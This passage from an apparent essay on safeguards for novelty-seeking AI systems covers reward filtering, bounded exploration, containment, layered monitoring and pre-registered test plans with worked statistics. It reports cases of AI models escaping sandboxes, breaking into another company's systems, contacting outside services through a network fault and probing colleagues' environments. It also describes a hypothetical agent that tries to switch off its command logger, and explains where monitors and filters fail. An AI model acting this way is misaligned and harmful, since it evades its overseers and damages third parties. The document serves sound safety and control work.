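The operator first has to choose a domain for the programme. A joke-writing system can be as strange as the operator wants, because a bad joke wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time. However, a programme limited to such a low-stakes domain gives up any discoveries it might have made in medicine or engineering. A system that can only write jokes can't delete files, which is clear without an experiment. But the stakes depend on what the system can access as well as on its subject, so a writing assistant that can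 email its drafts to strangers is no longer low-stakes.

The next safeguard is to separate ideas from actions. The model may propose anything, but other software carries out only what a person or a fixed rule has approved. An agent could describe five radical redesigns of a database without changing the data. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave, makes a similar distinction. Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when it thinks a question through, but by default it should act in conventional ways. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so an operator needs a barrier that works even when the model's training fails.

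Summer Yue's inbox had no such barrier, because the rule about waiting for approval existed only as text in the agent's input. If the mail account had blocked any deletion Yue hadn't confirmed, the loss of that text would hardly have mattered.

Separating proposing from acting rules out discoveries that come only from trying things. Novelty search solved the deceptive maze because it used the places where robots actually finished to guide the next round, and a list of proposed routes would not have provided that information. An agent can still make many such discoveries in a simulation or on a copy of the real data. No experiment seems to have compared the novelty and harm of agents with and without this separation.

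### Limiting what the search rewards and how far it moves

In training, the operator should filter outputs for harm and quality before rewarding novelty, because otherwise a high novelty score can outweigh the penalty for harm. Suppose the reward is quality plus novelty, minus 0.5 for a harmful answer. A harmless answer with a quality of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.3 scores 0.9, while a harmful one with the same quality and a novelty of 0.9 scores 1.0. Giving harmful answers no reward would put the harmless answer ahead. Hu and colleagues tested a similar rule in mathematics, where only correct answers could earn the novelty bonus, and accuracy rose. Harm is harder to check than a mathematical answer, so the result may not apply to filtering for harm.

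The filter's mistakes determine how much novelty is lost. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the rest. It removes 18 harmful outputs and 49 harmless ones. If the filter is more likely to reject unusual outputs, many of those 49 will be the ones the programme was set up to find. The two harmful outputs it misses are the only harmful ones that are rewarded, so training will produce more like them. The operator therefore needs a second measure of harm that isn't used in training.

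Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration within a fixed distance, ε, of behaviour known to be safe. If a robot arm has moved safely at 1 metre per second and ε is 0.2, it may try 1.2 but not 3. Once 1.2 has proved safe, it may try 1.4. Other methods they mention take account of how much the operator knows. In outline, such a method estimates the harm m that a candidate would do and the uncertainty s of that estimate, and allows the candidate only if

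m + κs ≤ limit, where κ sets how cautious the search is.

With κ at 2 and a limit of 5, a candidate with an estimated harm of 2 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4 and may go ahead. If its uncertainty were 3, it would score 8 and could not. As the operator learns more, the uncertainty s shrinks and more candidates fall within the limit.

This safeguard probably reduces novelty the most, because it forbids large jumps. While the limit holds, the system can't reach a good solution surrounded by dangerous ones. The safeguard also needs a measure of distance that is related to safety. Speed is a reasonable measure for a robot arm. In text, "delete the files after approval" and "delete the files without approval" differ by one word, and an embedding model would probably place them close together. Sheth and colleagues suggest that judge models could estimate novelty and risk instead, but the safeguard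 would then depend on how accurate those estimates are.

A budget on the rate of change is easier to apply. An operator might let a coding agent rewrite at most 50 lines of its own code per round, so that reviewers can keep up. A redesign of 1,000 lines then takes at least 20 rounds, and some redesigns will never happen because the half-finished versions fail. The operator also needs a limit on the total change from the original version, because small changes add up. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of budget for safety in systems built on language models.

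### How OpenAI contains its models

All of these limits depend on the system staying in the environment where its operator put it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls that were supposed to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and let each job resume only under stricter isolation. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company said its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

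OpenAI described its safeguards for models in development in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, three barriers surround a model in training. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the training job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers.

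During research, the company depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment (training a model to behave as intended) can yet prevent harm by itself. A model must pass a safety review before employees use it for real work. It can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so isolation offers little protection and alignment matters more. An operator with a creativity programme could use the same sequence of safeguards on a smaller scale.

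The barriers have failed once since July. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

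Deciding whether to intervene took the most time. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert was highest-priority, the teams missed that deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the switch breaks down. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue three or four in 35 seconds, but 900 in two and a half hours. An operator who gets a faster switch should also decide who may use it overnight.

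OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, and the stricter isolation has delayed research. The loss of novelty is harder to measure. An agent without the internet can't read a paper published yesterday, and a saved copy of the web goes out of date.

### Layers of review

People can't read everything a search produces. Reviewing 10,000 outputs a day at five minutes each would take 833 hours. If software flags 1% of them for a person to check, the review takes about eight hours. OpenAI uses several layers of automated checks. Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated systems, which investigate them and can alert staff.

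Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Two judge models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, which is a reason to make the layers as different as possible.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the model that had misbehaved during long tasks, replaying a small set of situations in which it had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model looked for a missing resource and tried, without success, to get into other employees' computing environments. Some operators would consider that more serious. A replay also tests only for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a creativity programme is likely to produce new ones.

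Review reduces novelty when reviewers reject outputs they don't understand. They can put unfamiliar outputs on hold instead, but this delays the most original work the longest.

### Testing again, and searching for failures

A system that keeps changing needs periodic safety tests. Ecoffet and colleagues note that even subtle changes to the starting conditions of an open-ended search may have effects that are very hard to predict, so passing a safety test in one run is weak evidence that the next run will be safe. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe after a single generous refund, which is a reason to test often.

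Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of showing a rise in harm when there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The operator can restrict the system at the first alarm and repeat the test on new prompts before deciding whether to abandon the programme.

Sheth and colleagues sensibly want the tests to change along with the system, but an operator who changes every test can no longer compare this month with last month. Keeping some tests fixed shows the trend and still leaves room for new tests, which may find new problems. Testing does not itself reduce novelty, but if the operator keeps only the versions that pass, the tests become part of the search. Versions that behave well only under test will then survive, as some of Ofria's self-copying programs did. Some tests should therefore not be used for selection.

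Novelty search can help write the tests. A person inventing 100 difficult cases will probably produce variations on a few themes. A quality-diversity search can instead fill a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and kinds of situation along the other, and keep the case in each cell that causes the worst failure. This gives developers a range of different weaknesses to fix before release. Das and colleagues' automatic search, for instance, found 720 tests that fixed agents always passed but self-changing agents often failed, though their experiment doesn't isolate how much variety contributed. Because such a search picks out failures, an operator needs a separate random sample to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

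### A plan for a writing assistant

The numbers in this plan and the next are illustrative. It is important that the operator writes them down before seeing any results, because it is tempting to raise a limit that the system has just exceeded. AI companies do something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and timetables for evaluation as common features of the companies' safety policies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

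Suppose a company's writing assistant writes stories that are too alike. The company decides to try adding random personas to the prompt first, because it can undo that change at once.

1. **Baseline.** The company samples 64 answers from the current assistant for each of 100 typical requests, and does this twice to see how much the scores vary by themselves. After filtering for quality and familiarity, an average of six distinct answers remain.
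2. **Novelty target.** The new version should give nine, and its average quality may fall by at most two points out of 100. A panel of readers who don't know which version wrote which stories must also find the new ones more varied.
3. **Harm measure.** The main measure is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Reviewers judge the content, since a villain's threatening speech may be harmless and a polite recipe for poison is not. They also read a random sample of ordinary stories for unsafe material that nobody asked for.
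4. **Largest acceptable rise.** The current rate is 1%, and the company will accept a rise of less than one percentage point. It receives 5,000 harmful requests a month, so a one-point rise would mean 50 more harmful answers. Whether 50 is tolerable depends on what they contain, and for the most dangerous kinds of request the company sets the limit at none.
5. **Sample size.** Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 harmful prompts per version.

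The test has to reproduce what users receive. If the new version showed five answers instead of one, the chance that a user sees a harmful one could rise from 1% to 4.9%, exceeding the limit even though the model was no worse. The company therefore generates several stories but shows only one, picked at random from those that pass the filter.

The company then compares the two versions. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates and n is the number of prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the rise is

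(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, so a test that runs both versions on the same prompts needs a different one. If the old version gave 23 harmful answers, these are three possible results for the new one:

| Harmful answers out of 2,300 | Rise in points | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 | Continue |
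| 35 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.2 | Restrict |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Stop |

With 35 harmful answers, the interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test would show no significant difference. But the interval also includes a rise of more than one point, so the company has not shown that the new version is within its limit.

Suppose the result is 35, and most of the additional harmful answers came from requests for crime stories. The company goes back to the old prompt for crime, keeps the personas for everything else, and tests this version on 2,300 new prompts. It also decides in advance how many revisions it will try. A version whose true rise is exactly one point has about a 2.5% chance of passing, but if the company tested ten such versions, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed.

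### The same plan for a coding agent

Now suppose the company wants an agent to find new ways of speeding up its software. The baseline is the present agent with the same tools and model. The company measures novelty by counting the distinct approaches that make a program faster while it still passes its tests. New settings for an old approach don't count. The target is 30 distinct approaches per 100 tasks, up from 20.

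The company measures harm by the commands the agent issues, because the agent's own account of its work may be false. Every task runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's systems that contains invented customer records. An attempted violation counts even if the sandbox blocks it. Minor violations, such as reading a folder outside the task, occur in 2% of tasks at the start, and the company will accept a rise of less than two percentage points. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 tasks per version. The company allows no severe violations, which include destroying records, contacting an outside computer and tampering with the monitoring.

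Testing can do little to show that severe violations are rare. When none occur in n independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 1,140 tasks, that is 0.26%, or 26 severe violations in a year of 10,000 tasks. Lowering that limit to one a year would take 30,000 tasks without a severe violation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers paid $350 for 60 tasks. At that rate, 30,000 would cost about $175,000, and the company would have to pay again after every important change to the agent. It is cheaper to keep backups that the agent can't reach and deny it permission to delete records.

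An agent that passes the tests in the sandbox then gets read-only access to the real systems. After that, it may change one small service at a time, with a person approving each change. The company repeats the tests at every step and after every ten rounds of self-modification.

| Decision | Writing assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Novelty and quality targets met; whole interval for the rise in harm below 1 point | Novelty target met; whole interval for minor violations below 2 points; no severe attempts |
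| Restrict | Best estimate below 1 point, but the interval reaches it: use the old prompt where the harm occurs and test again | Best estimate below 2 points, but the interval reaches it, or reviewers can't explain a change: return to the sandbox, freeze self-modification and test again |
| Stop | Best estimate of 1 point or more; any answer in the most dangerous category; or novelty target still missed after the agreed number of revisions | Best estimate of 2 points or more; any severe attempt; or novelty target still missed after the agreed number of revisions |

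The company stops when its best estimate reaches the limit, even if part of the interval is still within it, because it would rather abandon a safe version than keep a harmful one. It also stops if the programme produces no extra novelty, since there is then no benefit to weigh against the risk.

Suppose the new agent finds 34 working approaches per 100 tasks. It commits 30 minor violations in 1,140 tasks, compared with 23 before, a rise of 0.6 percentage points (interval −0.6 to 1.9). The company would continue based on these figures. But in one task, the agent tried to switch off the program that records its commands, and the sandbox blocked the attempt. Under the rule it wrote down at the start, the company stops the agent, restores the earlier version and keeps the records to find out why the agent did this.
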